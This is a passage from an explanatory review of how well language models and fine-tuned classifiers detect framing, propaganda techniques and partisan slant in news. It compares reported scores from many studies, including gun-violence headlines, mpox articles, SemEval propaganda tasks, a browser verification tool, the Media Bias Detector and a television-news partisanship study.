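Some of these false alarms are debatable. Under Entman's definition, a writer who puts the victims' names first in a headline has selected an aspect of the story. None of the nine gun frames covers grief or victims, so coders using that list had no frame for such a headline. The "devastated" headline is debatable because the word is in quotation marks and may be the relative's own. Coders for *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* had so much trouble with cases like this that they eventually excluded quoted and indirect speech from their labels.

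Newer models are also sensitive to how a headline is worded. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that framing systematically shifted how severe and how misleading four Chinese models judged news headlines to be. Giving the models the article as well reduced the bias in their severity judgements by 54 to 80%, a benefit that a detector reading only headlines would not have.

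Pastorino and colleagues found 134 contested headlines when they reviewed the corpus. They also picked 134 clear headlines, such as "Two dead including shooter at Florida yoga studio" (not framed), and compared the models on both groups.

| Model | Accuracy on clear headlines | Accuracy on contested headlines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70% | 39% |
| Llama 3-8B | 75% | 28% |

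Pastorino and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to doubtful labels and partly to the models' trouble with nuance. But ambiguity alone can't explain an accuracy of 20%, because a model would match about half the labels even if they were random. GPT-4 mostly gave the opposite of the corpus label. It judged only 2 of the 85 headlines labelled "framed" to be framed, but 24 of the 49 labelled "not framed".

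The way the researchers chose the headlines probably explains much of the gap between 78% and 20%. They looked for labels that seemed wrong or open to dispute, and a model that reads headlines roughly as they do will disagree with those labels too. The labels on the clear headlines matched the reviewers' own reading, which raises the models' scores there. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-4 handles difficult cases.

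Agreement between models is more useful. All three gave the same answer on 62 contested headlines, but that answer matched the corpus label on only 8. They agreed on 72 of the clear headlines and matched the label on 64 of those. When several models agree on an answer that differs from the label, it is worth having a person check the label, though the person may still side with the corpus. For example, all three models called a headline about Muslim Americans raising money after the Pittsburgh synagogue shooting "not framed", and Pastorino and colleagues think they were right, but a coder choosing from the nine frames could reasonably have picked society and culture.

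Contested labels explain only a small part of GPT-4's errors. If the 1,300 reviewed headlines are typical of the corpus, excluding those with contested labels would raise its best accuracy from 67% to about 72%.

### Mpox coverage, task by task

The Gun Violence Frame Corpus dates from 2019, so general models may have seen the articles and their labels during training. Kunjar and colleagues avoided this risk by writing their own codebook for the mpox coverage and labelling the articles themselves. They also tested several steps of the research separately. The table gives the best result for each kind of model.

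| Who labelled | Is the article about mpox? (kappa) | Which of seven frames does it contain? (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Human coders, first round | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Human coders, after discussion | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Small trained models | 0.95 (DeBERTa) | 0.58 (BERT) |
| Open generative models | 0.89 (Llama, fine-tuned) | 0.65 (GPT-OSS) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 0.88 | 0.72 |

Checking relevance is nearly a solved problem, and the small models do it best. There is no comparable score for drafting the codebook. BERTopic, an older method that groups articles with similar meanings, covered four of the human coders' seven frames, while the generative model covered five. But BERTopic describes each group only with a list of keywords, which a person has to turn into a frame.

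Detecting the frames was the hardest task because even the human coders found some frames difficult to agree on. Before the two coders discussed their disagreements, their kappa was only 0.39 on global relations, 0.46 on broader health issues and 0.48 on epidemic preparedness. Discussion raised these figures to 0.71, 0.84 and 0.74. Claude's scores against the final labels were 0.51, 0.51 and 0.42, similar to the coders' agreement before discussion. On human-interest stories, where the coders' initial kappa was higher (0.64), Claude scored 0.88.

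Claude therefore performed about as well as a human coder who had read the codebook but not yet discussed it with a colleague. Kunjar and colleagues tried to approximate that discussion by giving the models human feedback or having a second model review their answers, but neither helped much. The comparison favours the humans in one way, because the gold labels came from one of the two coders, while the models had only the codebook, which may not include everything the coders settled in discussion.

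These single-frame figures are rough. Only 9 of the 100 test articles contained a human-interest frame, so one or two different answers would noticeably change the kappa.

### The same frames in another country

Daffara and colleagues came closer to holding the labelling rule fixed. They trained two multilingual encoders on American articles from the Media Frames Corpus, then tested them on other articles from that corpus and on 300 Brazilian articles in Portuguese. Coders labelled the Brazilian articles using a shortened version of the corpus's guidelines. The researchers also prompted several general models that had not been trained on either set.

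| Model | American articles: accuracy, F1 | Brazilian articles: accuracy, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 67%, 0.68 | 53%, 0.48 |
| Multilingual-E5, fine-tuned | 66%, 0.67 | 56%, 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 40%, 0.38 | 53%, 0.44 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 46%, 0.46 | 59%, 0.50 |

The fine-tuned models' F1 scores fell by 17 to 20 points on Brazilian data. This drop is better evidence of poor transfer than FLAN-T5's because the categories stayed the same. But the language, country and issues all changed, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them.

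The prompted models scored higher in Brazil than in the United States, partly because the scoring was easier. Two coders labeled the Brazilian articles, and an answer counted as accurate if it matched either one. Daffara and colleagues also calculated F1 separately for each coder and averaged the results, which removes this advantage. By F1, GPT-4o scored only four points higher in Brazil, where it was level with Multilingual-E5. The Brazilian labels were also more consistent than the American ones, and several frames hardly occurred, which may have made the task simpler.

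The fine-tuned models clearly outperformed the general models on American articles, but the two approaches were about equal on foreign ones. Several thousand labelled American articles would therefore probably not help a research team much in Brazil. A general model would probably not do well there either, since an F1 of 0.50 over 15 categories means many wrong labels.

GPT-4o was more accurate on frames that the original American coders had agreed on more often. Their agreement was the only significant predictor of its accuracy on the American articles. Daffara and colleagues suggest that the definitions of some frames are too vague for people or models to apply consistently. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the analysis included only 15 frames.

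The framing classifier in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026), a tool that helps people check online content, also has a middling average macro-F1 of 0.60 over nine languages, three of which were not in its training data. The tool's interface labels these frames "Topic", which lends some support to critics' view that broad frame categories are mostly topics.

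Zero-shot BERT-NLI's agreement with human coders also varied between datasets, so skipping the training doesn't avoid the problem. *Towards algorithmic framing analysis* concludes that nobody should trust such a model in a new context without first comparing it with human ratings there.

### Tests of newer models in 2026

Several studies published in 2026 tested newer models on framing, but they used different texts and frames, so they can't show how much better a current model would do on the gun-violence or mpox articles.

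The hardest test, in *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News*, covered eight time-related frames, such as urgency and nostalgia. GPT-5.2, prompted without examples, found 67% of the framed sentences, but only 34% of its flags were correct, for an F1 of 0.45. A fine-tuned version of the much smaller Qwen3-8B reached 0.57. Size alone didn't help much, since Qwen3 models with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters both scored 0.44.

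Only about 11% of the sentences in that corpus have a temporal frame. At that rate, GPT-5.2's scores correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.35 on whether a sentence is framed at all. The human coders' alpha on the same question was 0.61 for English and 0.72 for German. Ordinary news would be harder, because the researchers chose a sample with about 70% opinion articles to find more framed sentences.

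Many coding schemes assign no frame to most text. In *Clash of the models* (2026), which compares versions of BERT on five generic frames, coders found no frame in 68% of about 3,000 paragraphs. The researchers had to enlarge the sample twice to get enough examples of even three of the frames.

Some test sets make frame detection look more precise than it would be on ordinary news coverage. *Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (Adam, Maier and Kogler, 2026) tested the detection of threat and solution frames in climate coverage from two Austrian newspapers. A fine-tuned German BERT had an F1 of 0.83 for both frames, and Llama 4 Maverick, prompted with detailed rules and eight examples, had 0.78. But the researchers balanced the test set so that half of the sentences were framed, while about 23% of the sentences in the newspapers contained a threat frame.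 If BERT had the same error rates on the newspapers, its precision on threats would fall from 0.80 to about 0.55.

BERT's lead over Llama may also be inflated. Coders labelled whole passages, each sentence was given its passage's label, and Adam and colleagues split the sentences at random between training and testing. A sentence in the test set could therefore have a neighbour with the same label in the training set. This may also explain why giving BERT the preceding sentence helped a lot here, while extra context didn't help any model detect the temporal frames.

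Models also overflag frames in French headlines. In *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection*, Sobhy (2026) had three open models label headlines and took the majority answer, which doesn't correct errors that all three tend to make. Two outside coders labelled 499 of the headlines without seeing the models' answers. On the headlines where the coders agreed, the models had caught 86% of the threat framing, but only 42% of their threat flags were right. For wording that assigns blame, the figures were 81% and 58%.

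Claude Haiku 4.5 did far better on English-language headlines about the 2026 measles outbreak in Bangladesh. In *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained*, Ahmed (2026) had the model sort headlines into four categories: amplifying risk, assigning blame, reassuring, and neutral. On 153 headlines, it reached an accuracy of 93% and a kappa of 0.89 against the gold labels. The two human coders had a kappa of 0.48 with each other. They disagreed on 67 headlines, which a third person settled by applying the codebook's rules. The 0.89 therefore partly measures how closely the model's use of the rules matched that person's.

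The rules were also easy to apply. Any headline that gave a number of deaths or cases counted as amplifying risk, even if it contained no alarming words. This rule makes labels consistent, but it counts a plain report of the death toll as a frame. The codebook counted blame only when a headline asserted it outright, and here the model erred in the opposite direction, undercounting blame by about 17%. How much a model overflags therefore depends partly on how the codebook defines each frame.

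GPT-5.2 also did well on Reddit comments in *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026). Two coders labeled the narrative frame of 250 comments with an agreement of 0.70, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.78 against their labels. But that score covers only the comments on which both coders agreed, which leaves out the hardest ones.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) offers the broadest comparison. It tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on yes-or-no labelling tasks based on 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per study. Most of the tasks weren't about framing, though one, on the treatment of climate change as a security issue, came close. The three researchers labelled the same texts independently. Except for one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the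 humans about as often as the humans agreed with each other. The models also disagreed most on the texts that divided the humans.

This supports the suspicion that some of the models' errors in frame detection come from ambiguous texts or codebooks. It doesn't show that a model is as good as a trained team, because Nakamura and colleagues ruled out discussion so that the humans would know only what the models knew. In the mpox study, discussion raised the human coders' agreement from moderate to very high. However, clarifying one vague codebook increased agreement both among the humans and between humans and models, so a team may be able to give a model some of the same benefit by writing down what it settles in discussion.

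GPT-5.5 helped write the codebooks, which might have made them easier for models to follow. Nakamura and colleagues repeated the analysis on three studies with their original codebooks and got the same main results.

Models now match a human coder working alone on many labelling tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 had already done about as well on the mpox frames in 2025. False alarms on rare frames were still a serious problem for GPT-5.2. The table below compares prompted and trained models across topics, languages and units of text. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the test sets differ in how many frames they use and how common those frames are.

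| Topic | Language | Unit | Prompted model | Trained model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun violence | English | Headline | GPT-4: 67% accuracy | FLAN-T5: 79% accuracy | Pastorino and colleagues |
| Mixed topics | English | Headline | GPT-4: 80% accuracy | FLAN-T5: 69% accuracy | Pastorino and colleagues |
| Measles outbreak | English | Headline | Claude Haiku 4.5: 93% accuracy | – | Ahmed |
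| Mpox | English | Article | Claude Sonnet 4: F1 0.72 | BERT: F1 0.58 | Kunjar and colleagues |
| US policy issues | English | Article | GPT-4o: F1 0.46 | XLM-RoBERTa: F1 0.68 | Daffara and colleagues |
| Brazilian politics and economy | Portuguese | Article | GPT-4o: F1 0.50 | Multilingual-E5: F1 0.50 | Daffara and colleagues |
| Climate threats and solutions | German | Sentence | Llama 4 Maverick: F1 0.78 | German BERT: F1 0.83 | Adam and colleagues |
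| Time-related frames | English and German | Sentence | GPT-5.2: F1 0.45 | Qwen3-8B: F1 0.57 | *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* |

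## Detecting propaganda and persuasion techniques

A frame label describes what a text emphasizes. Other researchers mark individual words and phrases used to persuade through emotion or faulty reasoning. In the headline "Government's heartless cutbacks leave thousands without essential services", they would mark "heartless" as loaded language. They would probably mark nothing in "Government announces reduction in funding for public services", although its framing favors the government.

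Researchers call these devices propaganda techniques or persuasion techniques, and the two names mean almost the same thing. But "propaganda" implies intent, which the labels don't record. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) quotes a 1938 definition of propaganda as "deliberately designed" to influence people. Coders can't see a writer's intentions, so they mark the devices, and a state propagandist and an angry columnist could use the same loaded word.

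### The Propaganda Techniques Corpus

Early detectors classified whole articles. Researchers rarely had labels for individual articles, so they labeled each one using the website Media Bias/Fact Check's rating of its outlet. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* that these labels are noisy. Propagandistic outlets publish some neutral reports to look credible, and respected outlets sometimes run articles that push an agenda.

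A later check suggests that labelling articles by outlet adds considerable noise. QProp labels about 51,000 articles this way, about 11% of them as propaganda. For *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026), three annotators read 500 random articles from QProp's training portion. They settled on a label for 481 and judged 135 of those (28%) to be propaganda. Some of the gap may come from a broader idea of propaganda, but the outlet labels clearly don't tell us much about single articles.

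Labelling articles by their outlet can also inflate a classifier's score. If the same website supplies articles for both training and testing, the classifier can score well by recognising the site's house style or favourite subjects, and then fail on sites that were not in its training data. Of the 451 articles that Da San Martino and colleagues collected in 2019, 372 came from 13 outlets rated propagandistic, and three of those outlets supplied 244. A program that recognised only those three sites would find about two-thirds of the articles that outlet labels would mark as propaganda.

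The researchers therefore had phrases labelled by hand. They first tried ordinary annotators, who tended to miss propaganda that matched their own beliefs, and then hired six professionals. The resulting Propaganda Techniques Corpus covers 18 techniques. Loaded language and name calling make up just over half of the 7,485 marked passages. Other techniques are very rare, such as straw man (misrepresenting an opponent's position to make it easier to refute), with 15 examples, and bandwagon (arguing that everyone else is doing it), with 17.

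The list is meant to include only techniques that a coder can judge from the article alone. It leaves out card stacking, which a coder could only detect by comparing several sources. So a report that persuades by omitting the other side, which Entman would count as framing, can go unmarked. Even techniques on the list sometimes require outside knowledge. The 2020 paper's example of minimization is Donald Trump's statement that the coronavirus "risk to the American people remains very low", but a coder would have to know the actual risk to judge whether the statement minimized it.

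Two annotators marked each article separately, and their agreement was low at first. The researchers measured agreement with gamma, a statistic that accounts for both the position and the label of each mark. The two pairs of annotators scored 0.30 and 0.34 on position alone, and 0.24 and 0.28 when the labels also had to match.

Most of this disagreement came from oversights. In 11,122 cases only one annotator had marked a passage, and the team kept 53% of these after discussion with a third person. The annotators' agreement with the final labels ranged from 0.42 to 0.76, but they had helped decide those labels. If trained professionals miss this much on a first reading, the final labels probably miss some techniques too, and some of a detector's apparent false alarms may be correct.

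### From 18 techniques to 25

SemEval is an annual series of competitions in which organisers release labelled texts and rank teams on a hidden test set. In 2020 the organisers added 90 test articles to the corpus and cut the list to 14 techniques by merging some rare ones and dropping another. They also split the job into two tasks, one to find the passages that contained a technique and the other to name the technique in passages the organisers had already located.

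Forty-four teams submitted results. The best F1 for finding passages was 0.52, though the organisers later found a scoring bug, which made little difference to the ranking. The best system for naming the technique used reached 0.62. It scored 0.77 on loaded language and 0.08 on the merged category of bandwagon and "reductio ad Hitlerum" (discrediting an idea by linking it to a hated group).

One team ranked first on the development set, where it could submit as often as it liked, with a score of 0.53 for finding propaganda passages. On the hidden test set, it scored 0.36 and ranked 25th. Any newsroom that tunes a detector on a small set of articles and trusts the resulting score could see a similar drop on new articles.

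The 2023 competition expanded the list to 23 techniques in six groups: attack on reputation, justification, simplification, distraction, call, and manipulative wording. Systems had to identify every technique in a paragraph, in nine languages, three of which had no training data. *KInITVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (2023) reports that some techniques had no examples in some languages, even though the training and development sets held 26,663 paragraphs.

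Razuvayevskaya, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison between parameter-efficient techniques and full fine-tuning*, later beat the best official results in eight of the nine languages. They tested methods that freeze most of a model and train a small number of added or selected parameters. These methods cut training time by 32 to 44%.

| Year | Number of techniques | Task | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
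| 2019 | 18 | Decide whether a sentence contains a technique | F1 0.61 |
| 2019 | 18 | Find the passage | F1 0.39 |
| 2019 | 18 | Find the passage and name the technique | F1 0.23 |
| 2020 | 14 | Find the passage | F1 0.52 |
| 2020 | 14 | Name the technique in a given passage | micro-F1 0.62 |
| 2023 | 23 | Name the techniques in a paragraph, nine languages | micro-F1 0.42, macro-F1 0.24 |

The 2023 figures are averages for a classifier that came out of this research and now runs in a public tool. The rows don't form a trend, because the texts, the number of techniques and the scoring all changed. Even the improvement from 0.39 to 0.52 on passages partly reflects a change of test set. At least three additional experts had checked the labels in the newer set.

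A 2025 competition on Slavic languages extended the list to 25 techniques and applied it to parliamentary debates and social media. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) contains part of the data. Annotators found at least one technique in 46% of sentences from Polish parliamentary debates, 50% from Bulgarian ones and 59% from Russian Telegram posts. In the 2019 test set, drawn mostly from outlets rated propagandistic, only 24% of sentences contained one. A high count of techniques is therefore poor evidence of propaganda by itself, since politicians often use them in parliamentary debates.

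SemEval-2025 Task 10, on narratives in online news, moved from persuasion techniques to the roles that articles give people and organisations. In one part, described in *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025), systems classify a named person or organisation as a protagonist, an antagonist or an innocent, and then assign a finer role. This part covers Bulgarian, English, Hindi, Portuguese and Russian. In the "heartless cutbacks" headline, the government would be an antagonist. These role labels are closer to frames than to techniques, because a writer can portray someone as a villain through the choice of facts, without using loaded words.

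### Why articles are easier than phrases

The detectors that Jose and colleagues built reach an F1 of 0.98 on whole articles, 0.82 on sentences and 0.30 on phrases. Part of the reason for the drop is that shorter texts contain less evidence. Articles in the 2019 corpus have an average of 17 marked passages, so a classifier can miss most of them and still detect the article's general tone. In a single sentence, the only evidence may be one word.

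Base rates exaggerate the difference between article and sentence scores. If articles are labeled by outlet, 82.5% of the 2019 articles are propaganda, and a program that always answered "propaganda" would have an F1 of 0.90. The same program would get 0.39 on the corpus's test sentences, because most of them contain no propaganda technique. The best sentence classifier in 2019 reached 0.61, a real improvement on 0.39, but an article classifier would have to exceed 0.90 to do better than that program.

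Detecting phrases is harder still because the detector has to find the right boundaries. Sentences in the corpus average about 112 characters, and marked passages average 47. If a detector marks a whole sentence of average length when the annotators marked only a 47-character phrase inside it, a sentence-level test would count this as fully correct. The phrase-level measure would give it a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.42 (47/112), for an F1 of 0.59. If the detector also names the wrong technique, it scores zero.

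This is one reason the 0.62 from 2020 is easy to misread. It is the accuracy of naming a technique when the organisers have already supplied the exact passage, which nobody does for a newly published article.

### A detector in a browser

Journalists can already use such a classifier. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (March 2026) describes a tool in a Chrome extension with more than 140,000 users, built by the University of Sheffield and the news agency AFP. The user pastes in a link, and the assistant extracts the text and runs several classifiers on it. Its persuasion classifier recognises the 23 techniques from 2023 and averages a micro-F1 of 0.42 and a macro-F1 of 0.24 over nine languages.

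The tool highlights sentences in the article where its classifier detects a technique. Hovering over a highlighted sentence brings up the technique, and a list beside the text shows all the techniques found. A slider sets how confident the classifier must be before the tool highlights a sentence.

For example, if trained annotators would apply 20 technique labels to an article, a classifier with precision and recall of 0.42 will also apply about 20. About eight will be right and 12 wrong, and the classifier will miss 12 that the annotators found. Moving the slider up should remove more of the wrong labels than the right ones, but the user will then miss even more techniques.

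The low macro-F1 means the errors are concentrated in the less common techniques, so a "loaded language" label is more reliable than a "straw man" label, though the interface doesn't make this obvious. The highlights may also be less accurate than the scores suggest, because the 2023 task scored whole paragraphs and the tool marks sentences.

The assistant's framing classifier does better, with a micro-F1 of 0.62. Its nine frames resemble the broad dimensions of the Policy Frames Codebook and include politics, crime, health and the economy. An article can have several frames, and the tool lists those above a confidence threshold.

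It also highlights the sentences that the model weighted most heavily. This may help a reader find the relevant passage, but it doesn't explain why the frame applies. The higher scores are partly due to the easier task of choosing from nine broad labels for a whole article instead of 23 narrow ones for a paragraph.

The developers surveyed 72 people at a fact-checking conference, who gave the assistant an overall satisfaction score of 3.56 out of 5. They also watched journalists and fact-checkers use it, and added pop-ups that explain what each classifier measures. These results show that professionals find the assistant fairly useful overall, but not whether wrong highlights mislead them. A fact-checker who treats a wrong highlight as a reason to reread a sentence loses only a few seconds, but someone who quotes the list of techniques as a finding about the article could be making a false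 accusation.

### Large models and fine-tuned encoders

*The UNLP 2025 Shared Task on Detecting Social Media Manipulation* (Kyslyi, Romanyshyn and Sydorskyi, 2025) describes the largest recent comparison, a competition on Ukrainian Telegram. Media experts marked ten techniques in 9,557 posts written in Ukrainian or Russian. Journalists and analysts first discussed which patterns count as manipulation and which might be acceptable during the active phase of the war. The labels therefore include a judgement about wartime ethics that coders in another country might not share.

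A team that fine-tuned Gemma 2-27B, a large open model from Google, won both parts of the competition. XLM-RoBERTa, a much smaller multilingual encoder, came third in naming the techniques and second in finding the passages.

| Task | Gemma 2-27B, fine-tuned | XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Name the techniques in a post (macro-F1) | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Find the manipulative passages (F1) | 0.64 | 0.60 |

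The larger model's advantage was small and depended on thorough training. Another team, whose abstract appears in the *Proceedings of the Fourth Ukrainian Natural Language Processing Workshop (UNLP 2025)*, scored 0.43 with XLM-RoBERTa but only 0.28 to 0.33 with a lightly tuned large model. A method based on word counts scored 0.32 to 0.36.

Performance on new Telegram channels would probably be a little lower than these scores. The organisers split the posts at random, so posts from the same channel could appear in both the training and test sets. They recommend separating the sets by channel and date in future. Language was also a clue, because 76% of the Russian posts contained manipulation, compared with 62% of the Ukrainian ones.

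*Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar, October 2026) compared prompting and fine-tuning Mistral Small 3.2, an open model with 24 billion parameters, on two sets of news articles. One was the 2020 corpus, and the other was 1,266 articles about protests in India, labelled with 20 propaganda techniques. Besides ordinary prompts, the paper tested a method that has the model write out its reasoning before marking passages. Over 25 rounds, the method kept a new piece of reasoning only if it led to more accurate marks on the training articles, then used the best pieces as examples.

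The table gives F1 averaged over techniques. The "shared text" measure gives credit for the longest stretch of text that the model's and annotators' passages share. The "2019 measure" was designed for the original corpus. The encoder is a system based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, that came third in finding passages in 2020.

| Method | India: shared text | India: 2019 measure | 2020 corpus: shared text | 2020 corpus: 2019 measure |
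|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder system from 2020 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Mistral, one example in the prompt | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Mistral, refined reasoning | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

Afroz and colleagues call the fine-tuned model an upper bound. It ranks first by the shared-text measure, but a prompt with a single example beats it on both sets by the 2019 measure. The study therefore doesn't settle whether fine-tuning is better than prompting, but it does show that a prompted model can outperform the 2020 encoder, unlike the lightly tuned model on Telegram. On the Indian articles, pairs of human annotators agreed with an average overlap F1 of 0.63, which gives a rough idea of the room left for improvement. The sample they annotated deliberately included ambiguous cases.

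The reasoning method did well on the Indian articles and badly on the 2020 corpus. Afroz and colleagues suggest that it needs examples on the same topic, which the Indian set provides because it covers only two events. Their own transfer test makes this doubtful, since the method scored higher on the 2020 corpus with examples from the Indian protests (between 0.19 and 0.22) than with examples from the corpus itself.

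None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026, so prompted models may do better now. But more capable models won't fix unreliable labels, and any system's scores will stay low as long as annotators disagree about where a technique begins and ends.

### Typical errors

The 2019 corpus labels propaganda techniques even when a reporter is quoting someone else. It marks "lefties" as name calling in a sentence about an official who dismissed protesters with that word, and it marks "BUILD THE WALL!" as a slogan in a sentence that attributes the words to Trump. A detector trained on these labels will flag quotations, which is correct under the codebook, but a reader would be wrong to take the highlight as criticism of the reporter.

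A detector that processes only the text can flag a factual warning as propaganda. The 2020 paper illustrates name calling with the headline "WHO: Coronavirus emergency is 'Public Enemy Number 1'", which reports a health agency's warning. "Leave tonight, because the dam may fail" uses fear to get people to act, but it is manipulative only if the dam is safe, which the detector cannot check. In the Indian study, a model flagged a passage for the words "unlawful" and "not legally correct", although the annotators had found no persuasion technique there.

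**Sarcasm.** Models can also make the opposite error and miss persuasion that uses none of the usual words. In the same study, a speaker ridicules a promise of quick citizenship as "just a lollipop and a show-off". The annotators marked a persuasion technique in this remark, but the model found none.

The model sometimes marked too much or too little text. In one Indian article, the annotators marked a claim that an organisation was misleading people about a policy. The model also marked the next clause, in which people were asked for proof. In another, it marked only "targeting a particular community" and left out who was doing the targeting, which is what makes the phrase an accusation.

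Some techniques are hard to detect without context because they depend on what came earlier in an argument. Piskorski and colleagues report that even trained annotators struggled with whataboutism (answering a criticism by accusing the critic of hypocrisy), because changing the subject can seem relevant in a complicated debate. Repetition is a simpler case, since no single phrase reveals it. Three teams that wrote special rules for repetition in 2020 scored between 0.43 and 0.53 on it, while several others scored about 0.2.

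*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) found that articles from CopyCop, a pro-Russian network of imitation news sites, were vaguer and more subjective than French press articles and quoted fewer people. A detector might catch the vague wording, but none of the 25 techniques covers a lack of quotes.

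## From article labels to claims about news outlets

Most people use detectors to find out about many texts at once, for example whether an outlet leans to one side, whether coverage changed after an election, or whether one party's supporters are harsher than the other's. A researcher collects texts, labels each one, and usually calculates the share of an outlet's texts with a given label or their average score. The result depends on which texts the researcher chooses as well as on the labels, since an outlet's front page may lean differently from its full archive.

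### The Media Bias Detector

The largest public project of this kind for news websites opened in 2024 at the University of Pennsylvania. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Advances*, describes its methods. Five times a day, the project's software captures the homepages of 21 publishers, from the Associated Press and the *New York Times* to Breitbart. It ranks the articles on each page by their position, the size of the headline and any pictures, and copies the text of the top 30. The researchers label only the top 20 to save money, so any claim based on their data is about what a publisher displays most prominently. The published dataset has more than 140,000 articles from 2024, all from the project's first ten publishers.

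OpenAI's GPT-4o does most of the labelling, without being told who published the article. For each sentence, it marks whether the sentence has the form of a fact, an opinion or a quotation, whether its tone is positive or negative, and which party it mentions. For each article, it picks one of 33 topics, decides whether the piece is a report, an analysis or an opinion, and scores tone and political lean from −5 to +5, where +5 is strongly Republican. It scores the headline separately. The researchers also group articles about the same event to compare which facts each publisher included. All publisher-level figures are averages or shares of these labels.

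Three people checked each kind of label. The table compares how well they agreed with each other and how well the model agreed with them. Lean and tone scores use a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, and the other rows use kappa.

| Label | Sample | Between people | Model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article lean | 50 articles | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Article tone | 50 articles | 0.77 | 0.79 |
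| Report, analysis or opinion | 50 articles | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Article topic | 512 articles | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Sentence type | 1,011 sentences | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Sentence tone | 1,011 sentences | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Party mentioned in sentence | 1,011 sentences | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Event covered | One day's headlines | 0.92 | 0.92 |

GPT-4o agreed with the annotators about as closely as they agreed with each other. The researchers spread the 50 articles evenly from strongly Democratic to strongly Republican, which probably raised agreement on political lean for both the model and the annotators. Much of an ordinary day's news is near the middle, where articles are harder to rank.

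Publishers' average lean scores closely matched two earlier rankings, one based on what Facebook users shared (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and one on crowd workers' ratings (R² of 0.98). A high R² is not very surprising for ten publishers that include both HuffPost and Breitbart.

Haider and colleagues decline to give publishers a "bias score" because measuring bias requires an unbiased account for comparison, and nobody has one. Their scores for political lean can also mislead. The *Wall Street Journal* scored as the most neutral of the ten publishers, probably because it publishes so much business news. GPT-4o also tends to score articles supporting social justice movements as Democratic, even when they mention neither party. A companion paper, *Media Bias Detector* (2025), reports that the model associates climate change with Democrats and immigration and crime with Republicans,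 whatever the article argues. A publisher that covered immigration heavily but evenly could therefore look Republican. Comparing articles about the same event avoids most of this problem.

Haider and colleagues found that headlines lean more Republican than the articles under them. They argue that the short length of headlines can't explain this, since they saw no similar shift in tone. But their human checks covered articles, sentences and events, not headlines. Because headlines have so few words, a model may rely more on its associations between topics and parties when labeling them.

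The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o makes mistakes. They argue that random ones matter less once they average hundreds or thousands of articles.

### Twelve years of television news

*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, November 2026), a study from an overlapping team, covers far more material. The team scored 408,464 episodes that Fox News, MSNBC, CNN, ABC, CBS and NBC broadcast between January 2013 and March 2025. They split the closed captions into 3.5 million segments of about 800 words, or five minutes of airtime. GPT-4o scored 86,131 segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). Scoring every segment with GPT-4o would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a small neural network to imitate it and ran that network on the rest. Each episode's score is the average of its segments'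 scores.

Three trained research assistants scored 250 television segments, and GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the assistants' average. An older method, which learns partisan phrases from speeches in Congress, reached 0.85 when predicting the ideology of members of Congress but only 0.23 on these segments.

To see what the scores consisted of, the researchers read GPT-4o's explanations and drew eight features from them:

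- negative sentiment towards Democratic views, or towards Republican views
- reinforcement of Democratic views, or of Republican views
- blame for Democrats, or for Republicans
- inflammatory or derogatory language
- a focus on fact-based reporting

GPT-4o then marked which features each segment had, and the researchers fitted a formula that adds or subtracts points for each one. A segment with none of them gets 50.4. Reinforcing Republican views adds 17.1 points and blaming Democrats adds 6.8, so a segment that does both and nothing else gets about 74. Reinforcing Democratic views subtracts 10.4. Inflammatory language adds only 1.2, and fact-based reporting barely changes the score. On segments not used to fit it, the formula explained 73% of the variance in scores. The neural network, which used a numerical summary of the full transcript, explained 80%.

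The 73% is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4o supplied both the scores and the features, which came from its own explanations. When Dutta and colleagues refitted the formula to estimate what human labels would give, the six party-related features kept their direction and the fit improved slightly, though the same three assistants had supplied both the features and the scores. The feature "reinforces Republican views" is also close to what a conservative score means. The formula is therefore a useful breakdown of slant, but it doesn't explain what causes it.

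Fox reinforced Republican views in 70% of its segments and criticised Democratic views in 62%. MSNBC criticised Republican views in 53% and reinforced Democratic ones in 39%. Over 90% of Fox episodes scored outside the 40 to 60 range, against about 55% for MSNBC and 30% for CNN. MSNBC and CNN moved left after the 2016 election and back towards the centre after the 2020 one, while Fox moved right after both. ABC, CBS and NBC stayed close to 50, partly because they spent about three-quarters of their airtime on crime and on subjects outside the study's list of political topics.

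Since GPT models tend to lean left, Dutta and colleagues had four other models label the same 10,000 episodes that GPT-4o had labelled.

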